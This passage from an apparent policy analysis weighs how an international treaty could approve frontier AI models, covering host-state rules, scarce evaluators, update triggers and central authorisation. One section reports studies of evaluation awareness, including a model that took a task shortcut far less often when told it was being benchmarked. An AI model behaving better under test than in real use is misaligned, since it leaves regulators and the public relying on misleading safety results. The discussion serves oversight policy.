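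The simplest solution is to exclude open-weight models from the passport. But universities and small companies might then lose models they can adapt and run cheaply, and anyone could still download the weights from a country outside the treaty. Alternatively, the treaty could require all participating states to agree before a developer publishes the weights of a model above a certain level of ability. Iceland alone could then block publication everywhere, which its larger partners might not accept.

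### Few evaluators, and models that suspect a test

Few organisations can examine a frontier model thoroughly. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements or make it skip some releases. If six of the treaty's 27 countries could each complete one evaluation a month, 26 host evaluations of Heron would take them more than four months, with no time left for other models.

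The shortage may be partly legal. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that, outside the EU, the main gap in evaluation was authority rather than capability. Some governments might therefore be able to test more if the law gave them access. But access to Heron would not give a small country its own experts on biological weapons.

Better staffing would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, AISI found that in 96% of runs Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. The underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some of these properties were weakening faster than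 expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic tried to measure when this suspicion affected a model's behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objected that the company had not shown how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

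In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a related Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. With the same statement, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice called the results tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

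If Heron behaved better in British tests than in normal use, all 26 hosts would rely on the same misleading result. Repeating the test in Japan would not help much if Heron recognised that test too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) warns that evaluation becomes "safety theatre" if developers see how a model behaves in real use while regulators see only its test results. Clause 5 would therefore need to give the home authority regular access to records of real use, protect users' privacy, and let the authority share its findings with host authorities.

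### Six possible remedies

A closed list of permitted host-state rules would limit the first problem, the build-up of such rules. The list could allow requirements for interface languages, AI labels, age checks, a complaints contact and outside filters that only add refusals. Any other host rule within the treaty's field would need an amendment. The list would have to be precise, because a "local contact" could mean anything from an email address to an office with ten employees. Even with a precise list, a state could act under another law, as Italy did with data protection law.

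A time-limited emergency power would let a host stop sales without waiting for the home authority. Suppose Korea finds that Heron gives Korean teenagers dangerous medical advice. Korea could suspend sales for 30 days and send its evidence to Britain and the other hosts. The order would lapse after 30 days unless a dispute panel extended it. The EU lets urgent data-protection measures last up to three months, but that would be a long interruption for a model that may soon be out of date. A short limit protects developers only if the treaty also prevents Korea from reissuing the order without new evidence.

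After those 30 days, a panel drawn from countries other than Britain and Korea would make a binding decision. It could lift the Korean order or extend it to all 27 states. It could also strike down a host rule that was not on the closed list. After the attack on its hospital, Iceland could ask the panel for a suspension in Britain. The fund directive's committee could not judge individual cases.

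A panel's ruling would need a penalty for states that disobeyed it. If Britain ignored a suspension, the other states could stop recognising British approvals, but they might hesitate if their own companies relied on British models.

Joint evaluation would let host states take part in the first test instead of running their own. Korean officials could supply requests in Korean, and Japanese experts could examine cyber risks, before Britain made its decision. If this raised the cost of home approval from €10 million to €15 million, the total with interface rules would be €25.4 million instead of €140 million. Governments have started to cooperate in this direction, for example through a British–German statement on AI safety that AISI announced in June 2026. But the developer would have to trust more governments with an unreleased model, and Japan might still want its own test if Britain overruled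 the Japanese experts.

With re-approval triggers, the review each of Heron's 24 yearly updates needs would depend on its effects. Suppose 18 change only the interface and need no approval. Five add tools, change safeguards or allow more computing per task, and each needs a partial retest costing €1 million. One introduces new weights and needs a full approval costing €10 million. The yearly cost would be €15 million, compared with €240 million if every update needed full approval.

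The developer should not decide alone which group an update belongs in, because apparently harmless training can have unexpected effects. A fixed set of tests, in every language in which the model is sold, could run automatically on each update to the model or its safeguards. If the results changed by more than an agreed amount, people would examine the answers, since Nikkumbh and colleagues found that automatic classifiers can exaggerate a change. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a register in which each safety claim has its own number and supporting evidence. Host authorities could then see which claims an update had put in doubt without waiting for a new report.

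Central authorisation would replace the British authority with a body run by all 27 countries. Developers could no longer choose a lenient home state, and the body could suspend Heron everywhere. Interface rules would still cost €10.4 million unless the treaty harmonised them too. The body would also need its own staff, inspectors with access to company secrets, and a court to review its decisions.

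| Remedy | Would it reduce the cost of host rules? | Would it cope with frequent updates? | Would it protect people who never bought the model? | Would it help with models that recognise tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Emergency power for hosts | No | No | Only from misuse by local customers | No |
| Binding dispute settlement | Partly, by removing unlisted rules | No | Yes, if the panel can suspend a model everywhere | No |
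| Joint evaluation | Yes, if hosts give up their own tests | Partly | Partly, by finding more dangers before release | Partly, through more varied tests |
| Re-approval triggers | No | Yes | Partly | Only if they also use records of real use |
| Central authorisation | It would end host tests but not interface rules | Only with triggers | Yes | No |

None of the six would recall published weights. Several depend on one another, since an emergency power needs a panel to end it, and even a central authority needs re-approval triggers. Regulators could begin joint evaluation and re-approval triggers by agreement. Binding settlement and central authorisation would need a treaty letting foreigners overrule a national government, which is probably the hardest item on the list to obtain.

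### The best case for each arrangement

The case for the passport is strongest for closed models that mainly affect their own users, in a group with several competent home authorities. New Zealand would get Heron on the same day as Japan, at a cost that the developer could recover. If the British authority were slow, the next developer could set up in Canada, which would give Britain a reason to speed up. A mistake by the British authority would not affect models from other home states. But developers could also leave an authority because it is strict, so this case depends on whether host states can tell careful work from lax work before something goes wrong.

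The case for a central authority is stronger for a model that could help people attack hospitals or power stations abroad. A body answerable to all 27 countries would have more reason than Britain to take victims abroad into account, and it could pool scarce evaluators. As with the EU's AI Office, however, no second authority would catch its mistakes. Governments could reduce that risk by paying an independent team to check its approvals, though this would use up some of the evaluators that centralisation had saved.

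Supporters of host control can argue that the home authority may not know what to look for. British officials testing in English could miss a fault that appears only in Korean, and Korean voters would have no way to remove them for it. A host may also have hospitals, elections or electricity networks with weaknesses that outsiders don't understand. Different tests in different countries might catch behaviour that a model hides in a familiar test. These are good reasons to let Korea add Korean tests to the home examination, or run them itself if Britain refuses. They give much less support to making the developer pay Korea to repeat tests Britain has already done in English.
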